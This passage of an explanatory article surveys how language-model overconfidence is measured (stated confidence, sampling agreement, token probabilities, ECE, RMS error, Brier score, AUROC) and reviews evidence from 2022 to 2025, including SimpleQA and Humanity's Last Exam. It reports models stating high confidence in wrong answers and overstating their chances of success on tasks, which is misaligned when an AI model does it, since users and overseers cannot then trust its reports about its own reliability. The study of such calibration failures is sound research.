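# Overconfidence of frontier and reasoning models on new and very hard problems

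## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

A language model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its accuracy justifies. If it gives 100 answers, assigns them an average 90% probability of being correct, and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Overconfidence does the most harm when the user cannot check the answer. This is often true of problems that are new or at the limit of what a model can solve, because nobody has published a solution and few readers could spot a mistake. Since 2022, researchers have tested models on expert exam questions, new olympiad problems, new programming tasks, forecasts and unpublished research problems. Their results depend a good deal on the kind of model they tested, how they obtained the confidence figure and which statistic they computed from it.

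### Chat models and reasoning models

Every language model discussed here generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it may try an approach, drop it and recheck a result. Developers usually train this behaviour by giving the model problems whose answers software can check and rewarding the attempts that reach the correct answer.

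OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, says a model's chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for these tokens but see at most a summary of them. They can also choose the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model may think before it answers. The levels run from "none" to "xhigh", though not every model offers all of them. The same model can behave like a chat model at the lowest level and like a reasoning model at the others, so the distinction between the two kinds has blurred.

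### Asking, sampling and reading probabilities

The simplest way to learn how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had each model give a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. That number is the model's stated confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) also tried asking the model for several guesses with a probability for each. In another variant, they showed the model its answer in a separate chat and asked how likely it was to be correct.

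Researchers must also decide how to score abstention, when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and scored every refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have favored the models that refuse most often on difficult questions.

The wording of the request affects the confidence a model reports. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept 99 trivia questions and a model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence again in equivalent words. Its reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the phrasing. A difference of that size between two studies may be due only to how they worded the request.

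Timing matters too, because a confidence given before the attempt and one given after it are estimates of different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two probabilities:

before: P(right | question)

after: P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in three attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, its confidence that it will succeed should be 30%. If it could recognise a sound solution, its confidence after the attempt would be close to 100% when the attempt had succeeded and close to 0% when it had failed.

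Evidence is mixed on whether confidence estimates are better when models make them after answering rather than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found modest improvements after answering, with the largest in mathematics. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures somewhat better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that a reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it reports an "advance" estimate, so they switched reasoning off for their short tasks.

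A researcher can also avoid asking for a number at all, put the same question to the model many times and count how often the answers agree. With M extra samples,

agreement = (number of samples that match the original answer) / M

If seven of ten samples match, the confidence is 70%. The method needs only the model's answers, but it requires M extra runs and fails when a model makes the same mistake each time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples per question. All three repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. Those counts are small, but they show why agreement on its own is poor evidence of correctness. The method also works better for short answers than for long ones, since two correct proofs of a theorem may share almost no sentences.

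Token probabilities are the third source. At each step a model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and a researcher with access to these numbers can multiply the ones belonging to the answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the formula for an answer of L tokens:

confidence = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token L)

where each probability takes account of everything written before. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own response, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

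The product of the token probabilities measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is right. Xiong and colleagues note that every word of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" follows naturally from the ones before it, though the claim is false. A correct answer can also get a low probability because the model divides its probability between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, no clear answer probability exists until the model commits to an answer, and that the signal saturates once the model has written the answer out in its reasoning. The experimenters had to cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length to get a usable reading.

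Most of the leading models are closed, meaning that the developer sells access without releasing the model itself. Outsiders see only what the interface returns, often without token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned these probabilities, and that Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave probabilities for the 20 likeliest candidates for each token, o1 and GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give five in some configurations. In October 2026, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reported that requesting token probabilities from the frontier model Astra returns only an error message, whatever the reasoning budget. Researchers can still sample repeated answers from closed models, but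 this adds to the cost. Asking a model to state its confidence works with all of them and costs almost nothing, so most of the evidence on frontier models consists of stated confidence.

### One set of ten answers, measured five ways

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, so its accuracy is 60%. It stated 90% confidence in five of the answers and 70% in the other five.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
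|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 30 points |

Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, yᵢ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and N for the number of answers. Overconfidence is the average of the differences:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Here the average confidence is 80%, and the model is overconfident by 20 points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

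Calibration is a stricter demand. It asks for agreement at every level of confidence: of the answers given at 90%, 90% should be right, and of those given at 70%, 70%. In symbols, P(right | confidence = p) = p. A model that is too sure on some questions and too unsure on others can have an overconfidence of zero and still be badly calibrated. To catch this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group (confₖ) with its accuracy (accₖ), weighting each group by its number of answers nₖ. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps:

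ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

For the ten answers, the weighted average gap is ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20 points. This equals the overconfidence only because the model was too sure in both groups.

The RMS calibration error (RMS stands for root mean square), which Phan and colleagues report, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

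That gives √(½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.3²) = √0.05, or about 22%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS figure is never below the ECE for the same groups.

Both measures depend on how the predictions are grouped. *AugMix* (2019), an image recognition paper that gives the RMS formula, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each group. For their ECE, ffrench-Constant and colleagues divide the confidence scale, from 0% to 100%, into ten equal ranges. Putting all ten answers above into a single group would lower the RMS error from 22% to 20% with no change in the model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such choices can change which method ranks first.

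The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81; each right answer at 70% adds 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49. The sum is 2.50, which divided by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25. Lower scores are better. Statisticians like this measure because a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.33 if it states 90%. But Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are hard to compare. Someone who guesses blindly on four-option questions and states 25% confidence can expect 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 of the model in the example.

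None of these figures shows directly whether a user could tell the good answers from the bad. That ability is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong one) + ½ P(tie)

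Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. The next table uses the same ten answers and changes only the model's stated confidence. In the middle column, the model states 60% every time. In the last column, it states 80% instead of 90%, and 40% instead of 70%.

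| Measure | 90% and 70% | Always 60% | 80% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to distrust. Finlay and colleagues give this as the reason for never reporting ECE alone. In the last column, lowering the stated confidence removed the overconfidence but didn't change how well the model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability to distinguish. Lin and colleagues describe its standard decomposition as a calibration term, minus a term for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by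 overall accuracy. For the original ten answers, this gives 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25.

A change in accuracy alone can also change a model's measured overconfidence. If a newer model still stated 80% confidence on average but got eight of ten answers right instead of six, its overconfidence would disappear, even though it had become no more cautious. When nearly every answer is wrong, the calibration error is close to the average stated confidence.

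### New problems and hard problems

A model's training data stops at a date called the training cutoff. If a test's questions or answers are in that data, the test is contaminated, and the model may be reproducing a solution instead of finding one. Contamination distorts measurements of confidence as well as accuracy. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer will look well calibrated on questions whose answers it has memorized, but new questions will reveal its overconfidence.

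Test writers use problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff, or keep their questions secret, to reduce the chance that the model saw them in training. Phan and colleagues published their exam but held back a private set of questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote all 200 of their questions by hand and keep them private.

Newness and difficulty are separate properties, as two categories in *Confidence Bench* illustrate. One sample question asks for the third decimal digit of the square root of 867, multiplied by the square root of 456 and rounded. It comes from no existing test, yet nearly all the models did well on this category, with correspondingly high confidence. Another asks for the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The book dates from 1998, but its age doesn't make the word easier to recall, and a volunteer with internet access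 and one minute per question got 56% of the word questions right. A conjecture that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for fifty years is an extreme example of a hard problem that isn't new. A test whose questions are both new and hard therefore cannot show, by itself, which property made a model overconfident. Such a test also needs a correct answer key, because an error in the key makes a confident right answer look overconfident.

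### Wrong answers, flawed arguments and bad forecasts

The most obvious failure is stating high confidence in a wrong answer, such as when a model gives the wrong enzyme or integer with 95% confidence. All the measures above apply directly to this failure.

Flawed arguments presented as complete are harder to count. A model asked for a proof may assume what it had to show, or skip the difficult step with a phrase like "it is easy to see", without stating how confident it is as a percentage. Somebody has to read the argument line by line, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right final result. Researchers can still ask the model for a probability. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) had models state one while writing proofs for 398 problems in theoretical computer science, then used the RMS formula from *Humanity's Last Exam* to compare these probabilities with whether a verifier accepted each proof.

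Models can also be overconfident before they start a task, by overestimating their chance of success. Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, had them attempt the tasks separately, and subtracted the true success rate from the predicted one. *Blind Spots* (2026) made a similar comparison for tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of its two test sets, predictions exceeded results by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. This kind of overconfidence can do harm before there is any answer to check. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models simulated contracts that paid a dollar for a solved task and took a dollar for a failed one. The models chose sensibly given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted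 work they should have turned down.

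## Early evidence that models knew what they knew, 2022 to 2024

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities three language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. But over the next four years, studies of much larger models suggested that models had some sense of what they knew, and that it improved with size.

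### Two self-evaluation tasks

The fullest case for this view came from Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). These were base models, trained to predict text, with no further training as assistants.

The experimenters began with multiple-choice questions, labelling the options with letters and recording the probability the model gave each letter. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the biggest model was well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The biggest model was also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that are hard for language models, so difficulty alone did not ruin calibration. However, calibration depended heavily on the question format. When the experimenters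 replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

Judging its own answer is harder for a model than weighing listed options against each other. Kadavath and colleagues used two tasks to test this ability. In one, called P(True), the model estimated the probability that an answer it had already written was correct. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, Python programming and GSM8k, a public set of grade-school maths problems. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which suggested to the researchers that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

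The model was well calibrated on this task only after the experimenters showed it 20 worked examples from the same test. Without these examples, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers, and in arithmetic it was above 50% for almost all answers, right or wrong. Someone with a new kind of problem usually has no such examples to show the model.

The other task was to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering correctly, which Kadavath and colleagues called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. Then they tested the trained model on other subjects. The table gives the largest model's AUROC, a measure of how well P(IK) separated the questions the model could usually answer from the rest (0.5 is chance).

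| Test | After training on trivia only | After training on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8k maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but weakly to the other tests. Its calibration suffered more than its ability to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On the missing-word test, for example, it gave low probabilities for all questions, including those it could answer.

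The GSM8k row is the most relevant to new and hard problems, because GSM8k was the hardest of the five sets for the model and neither round of training included it. Broader training improved both discrimination and calibration on GSM8k, but the remaining error changed from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence.

It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflected self-knowledge, since a model could do well by learning which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions that only it could answer and 41% to those that only model B could answer. Model B's corresponding averages were 48% and 41%. Each model gave higher scores to the questions that only it could answer, but the difference was small. A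 model that mainly judges how hard a question looks will be overconfident on problems that look easier than they are.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into the assistant that people use. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for responses that people prefer. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in March 2023, it published calibration plots from before and after post-training. The plots compared the probability that the model gave each option with how often that option was right, on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The base model's points lay almost exactly on the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the ECE was 7.4 points.

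Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same kind of damage a year earlier. A version of their model that had gone through RLHF appeared very badly calibrated, but they could largely repair it on three tests by changing one setting, the temperature T:

new probability of an option ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of T = 2.5 throughout, which changes probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options to about 86% and 14%. The adjustment makes every probability less extreme but never changes which option the model prefers. Its success suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's preferences without reordering them. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do harm that no such adjustment could undo.

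The view that calibration improves with scale persisted despite these findings. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on questions where it gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

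*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of a model's answers. It found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, but that post-training on preferences could break this calibration.

### Stated confidence on SimpleQA

People who chat with a model see its words but not its token probabilities. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested stated confidence with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released at the end of October 2024. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The questions were hard because the facts were obscure. The facts weren't new, since every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

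The prompt asked for the model's "best guess" and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Wei and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 equal ranges of confidence and compared each range with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with confidence. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better than o1-mini. But the models' accuracy was consistently well below their stated confidence.

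The researchers plotted this gap without reducing it to a single number. Their accuracy results do show how low the confidence should have been.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |

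With this record, GPT-4o would have needed an average confidence of just under 40% to avoid overconfidence, and GPT-4o-mini under 10%. The Claude models abstained much more often than the GPT-4o models, but the answers they did give were still unreliable. Claude 3 Haiku left three quarters of the questions unanswered and got about four in five of its attempts wrong.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the overconfidence. The people who wrote SimpleQA's questions saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This filter lowers accuracy but may not lower confidence as much, so the same models might be less overconfident on obscure facts chosen without it. Errors in the answer key are a much smaller concern, since Wei and colleagues estimate that they affect around 3% of questions.

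Other researchers found the same pattern with different questions. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), calibration improved with each increase in size among four Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, but all the models tested were overconfident whenever they stated more than 50% confidence. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) also found that accuracy rose with confidence on questions about software development, but that every model was overconfident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's with newer models and still found high confidence in wrong answers across model families.

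Wei and colleagues also measured confidence without asking models to report it. They put each question to a model 100 times, took its most frequent answer and compared that answer's frequency with its accuracy. For every model, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer it gave in 70 of 100 runs had about a 70% chance of being right. When asked for a percentage, the same model overstated its confidence, leaving out much of the uncertainty that showed in how much its answers varied.

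### How dated and rewritten tests exposed contamination

Most of this evidence came from public tests or well-documented facts, so the answers could have been in the models' training data. Two projects in 2024 measured how much this inflated accuracy, one by using the dates of problems and the other by rewriting a familiar test from scratch.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and used their dates to compare models' results on problems from before and after their training cutoffs. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode and close to none of the September ones. Mistral's programming model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. GPT-4o also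 did worse on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onwards, around its cutoff.

Contamination is a better explanation for DeepSeek's drop than a run of harder contests, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode. Results on AtCoder, another contest site, were fairly stable for all models, so the extent of contamination depended on the source of the problems as well as on the model.

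Sorting problems by date doesn't ensure that the old and new ones are equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, addressed this by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people, without help from a language model, to imitate GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

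Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size. Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8k, as a sign of whether it had memorised the test. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The relationship was modest, with several clear exceptions, and the researchers concluded that leaked questions were probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained on material that resembled GSM8k, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

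The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets, and weaker models kept much of their ability. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Newness alone therefore barely lowered the best models' accuracy at this level of difficulty. But grade-school arithmetic was already easy for them, so the result doesn't show how they would do on new problems at the limit of their ability.

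Neither project asked the models how confident they were. If DeepSeek's model had stated 60% confidence in every LeetCode solution, it would have appeared well calibrated on the May problems but overconfident by about 60 points on the September ones. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, it was still unclear whether a model's confidence would fall along with its accuracy on questions that were both new and much harder.

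## The expert exam of January 2025

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of new and very hard questions. The leading models were already scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, which made them hard to tell apart. Phan and colleagues, who ran the project, published a preprint at launch and a revised version in Nature a year later, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

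### How the organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors or researchers, or had graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

A question had to be original, have one short and unambiguous answer, and be hard to answer with a quick web search. Contributors could draw on their unpublished research and had to supply a detailed solution. Phan and colleagues' instructions to reviewers ruled out requests such as "Give a proof of...", because nobody could grade the responses automatically. HLE can therefore reveal confident wrong answers, but not flawed arguments that a model presents as complete.

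Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on the leading models of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. All the models had to fail a question that called for a written answer, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

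The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. These questions then went through two rounds of expert review. In the first, each question got one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the relevant fields, who scored it from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch") and suggested improvements. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

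About 6,000 candidate questions remained. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the final questions. They put some in the public exam and others in a private set, which the organisers hold back to detect models that have memorised the public questions. Phan and colleagues report no scores from the private set on their results page.

The public exam shrank after its release. The organisers rewarded people who reported errors, and they removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve and fixed the total at 2,500 on 3 April 2025. Audits of sample questions before the release led Phan and colleagues to estimate that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public answers.

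### Subjects, formats and an example

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, humanities and social science for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. The remaining 9% covers other subjects, and the reviewers' instructions allowed trivia and chess if the questions were difficult. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, and the rest require an exact answer, such as a number or short phrase. Around 14% of the questions include an image that the model has to interpret.

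One of the example questions in Phan and colleagues' paper is about hummingbirds, which have a small oval bone on each side, embedded in the sheet of tissue that attaches one of the tail muscles. The answer is the number of paired tendons this bone supports. A model with no information about the anatomy can still give a plausible small number.

### From a question to a calibration error

The prompt follows the one that Wei and colleagues used for SimpleQA. It instructs the model to give an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100%, so the model estimates its confidence after attempting the question.

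The format does not allow abstention, so a model that does not know the answer has to guess and state a low confidence. Stating low confidence does not raise its score on the main measure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE ranks models by accuracy, which gives no credit for "I don't know".

A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then grades each response. It picks out the final answer and checks it against the answer key, accepting equivalent forms (a decimal instead of a fraction, say) and small numerical differences. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so any mistake in the key carries over into the grade.

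The judge also records the model's stated confidence, or 100% if it finds none. A model that replied only "I don't know" would therefore count as wrong and completely certain. This rule could noticeably raise the calibration error of a model that often left out its confidence.

The last step is to compute the RMS calibration error. Phan and colleagues took their calculation from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper about making image classifiers more reliable. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses the same measure, with groups of about 100 answers instead of equal ranges of confidence, because confidence values are unevenly spread. At that size, HLE's 2,500 answers make about 25 groups.

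Here is the calculation for an invented model with 300 answers, of which 24 (8%) are right:

| Group of 100 answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 70% | 4% | 66 points |
| Middle | 90% | 8% | 82 points |
| Most confident | 100% | 12% | 88 points |

RMS calibration error = √( (0.66² + 0.82² + 0.88²) / 3 ) ≈ 0.79, or 79%

### Results for the launch models

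The Nature version gives these results for the models available when the exam came out. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 2.7% ± 0.6 | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 4.1% ± 0.8 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chat | 4.6% ± 0.8 | 88% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 8.0% ± 1.1 | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | Reasoning | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 73% |

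o1 got about twice as many questions right as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its calibration error was only one point lower. R1 did better on calibration. It cannot read images, so it answered only the text questions, but this does not explain its lower error. In an earlier set of results on the text questions alone, Phan and colleagues reported a calibration error of 92.0% for o1 and 81.8% for R1, at accuracies of 8.9% and 9.4%.

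Phan and colleagues argue that models with such low accuracy should recognise when a question is beyond them, but conclude that the models instead gave many wrong answers with high confidence. The figures support this conclusion, because a model with accuracy below 10% can only have a calibration error of 73% or more if it states high confidence in most of its wrong answers.

Average confidence shows the overconfidence more directly. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that o1 had stated 93% confidence on average while getting 8.0% of the answers right, a gap of 85 percentage points. The reported RMS error of 83% is slightly too low to fit these numbers, since it should never be smaller than that gap. Perhaps the software left out some answers, or the averages came from slightly different data. The discrepancy is too small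 to affect the conclusion.

The preprint originally reported even larger errors:

| Model | Error in the first results | Error in Nature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.9% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.1% | 88% |
| o1 | 93.4% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.8% | 73% |

Accuracy changed by about a point or less. Between the two sets of results, the organisers replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini as the judge and cut the exam from 3,000 questions to 2,500. Either change could have affected the calibration error. A gap of five or ten points between HLE results from different papers may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

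The preprint called high calibration error "indicative of confabulation/hallucination", meaning that the models were making things up, but the corresponding passage in Nature omits the phrase. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that the measure only captures how poorly a model estimates, after answering, its chance of being right. The objection is fair, because a model that invents an answer and gives it 5% confidence has still made something up but adds almost nothing to the calibration error.

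All five launch models had calibration errors above 70%. Of the newer models in the Nature version, GPT-5 had the lowest, at 50%. The organisers list these newer models separately because their developers had access to the public questions before releasing the models. The launch results are less likely to have been affected by such access.

### Why small differences near zero mean little

Four of the five launch models had helped to filter the questions, so their accuracy was low partly by design. They still got some answers right because a model's answers can vary between runs and guesses sometimes succeed. Phan and colleagues found higher accuracy on the multiple-choice questions than on the others. They kept questions in the exam even when models later answered them correctly, and they warn that small changes in accuracy close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

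The exam has about 600 multiple-choice questions. If each had five options, random guessing would get about 120 of them right, or 4.8% of the whole exam, which is more than any of the three chat models scored on all the questions. Their scores therefore reflect how well the filter worked as much as what the models knew. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro is about a dozen questions, well within the margin of error.

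The calibration errors of 73% to 89% are less sensitive to a few lucky guesses, which cannot account for errors that large. If a model's confidence stayed at 90% while its accuracy rose from 3% to 5%, its overconfidence would fall only from 87 to 85 percentage points.

### Accuracy and the length of the output

For the Nature version, Phan and colleagues also looked at whether longer reasoning went with better answers. They took six models released after the exam, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and sorted their responses by the number of tokens generated, including reasoning. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the token count, up to about 16,000 tokens (2¹⁴), and then fell. They conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better.

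This comparison cannot show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes. Models may write more on harder questions, in which case the longest responses would be the least accurate even if every additional step helped. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give a model the same questions under different length limits. The analysis also measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether the models became less confident when their reasoning ran past 16,000 tokens.

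## What a calibration error means when almost every answer is wrong, 2025

When a model gets nearly every answer wrong, its calibration error depends almost entirely on how much confidence it states. It can halve the error by stating lower confidence, without getting any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This became a practical problem in April 2025, when OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 had a calibration error of 34% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), compared with 83% for the older o1.

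### The measures at zero accuracy

Suppose a model gets every question wrong. Every group of answers then has an accuracy of zero, so the gap in each group is its average confidence, and the two calibration errors become:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × confₖ = average stated confidence

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × confₖ² )

When every answer is wrong, the RMS error is the root mean square of the average confidence in each group. A model that states 90% every time has an ECE and an RMS error of 90%. If it states 100% for half its answers and 80% for the other half, the ECE is still 90%, but the RMS error is 91%. Overconfidence, like the ECE, equals the average confidence, and the Brier score is the average of the squared confidence. The AUROC is undefined because it compares right answers with wrong ones.

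At an accuracy of 3%, the ECE can differ from the average confidence by at most 3 points, however confident the model was in its right answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a case with somewhat higher accuracy. A model called Laya gave its chosen answers an average probability of 71.6% and got 9.6% of them right. Its ECE was 64.6 points, only 7 points below its average confidence.

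### Thirty right answers in a thousand

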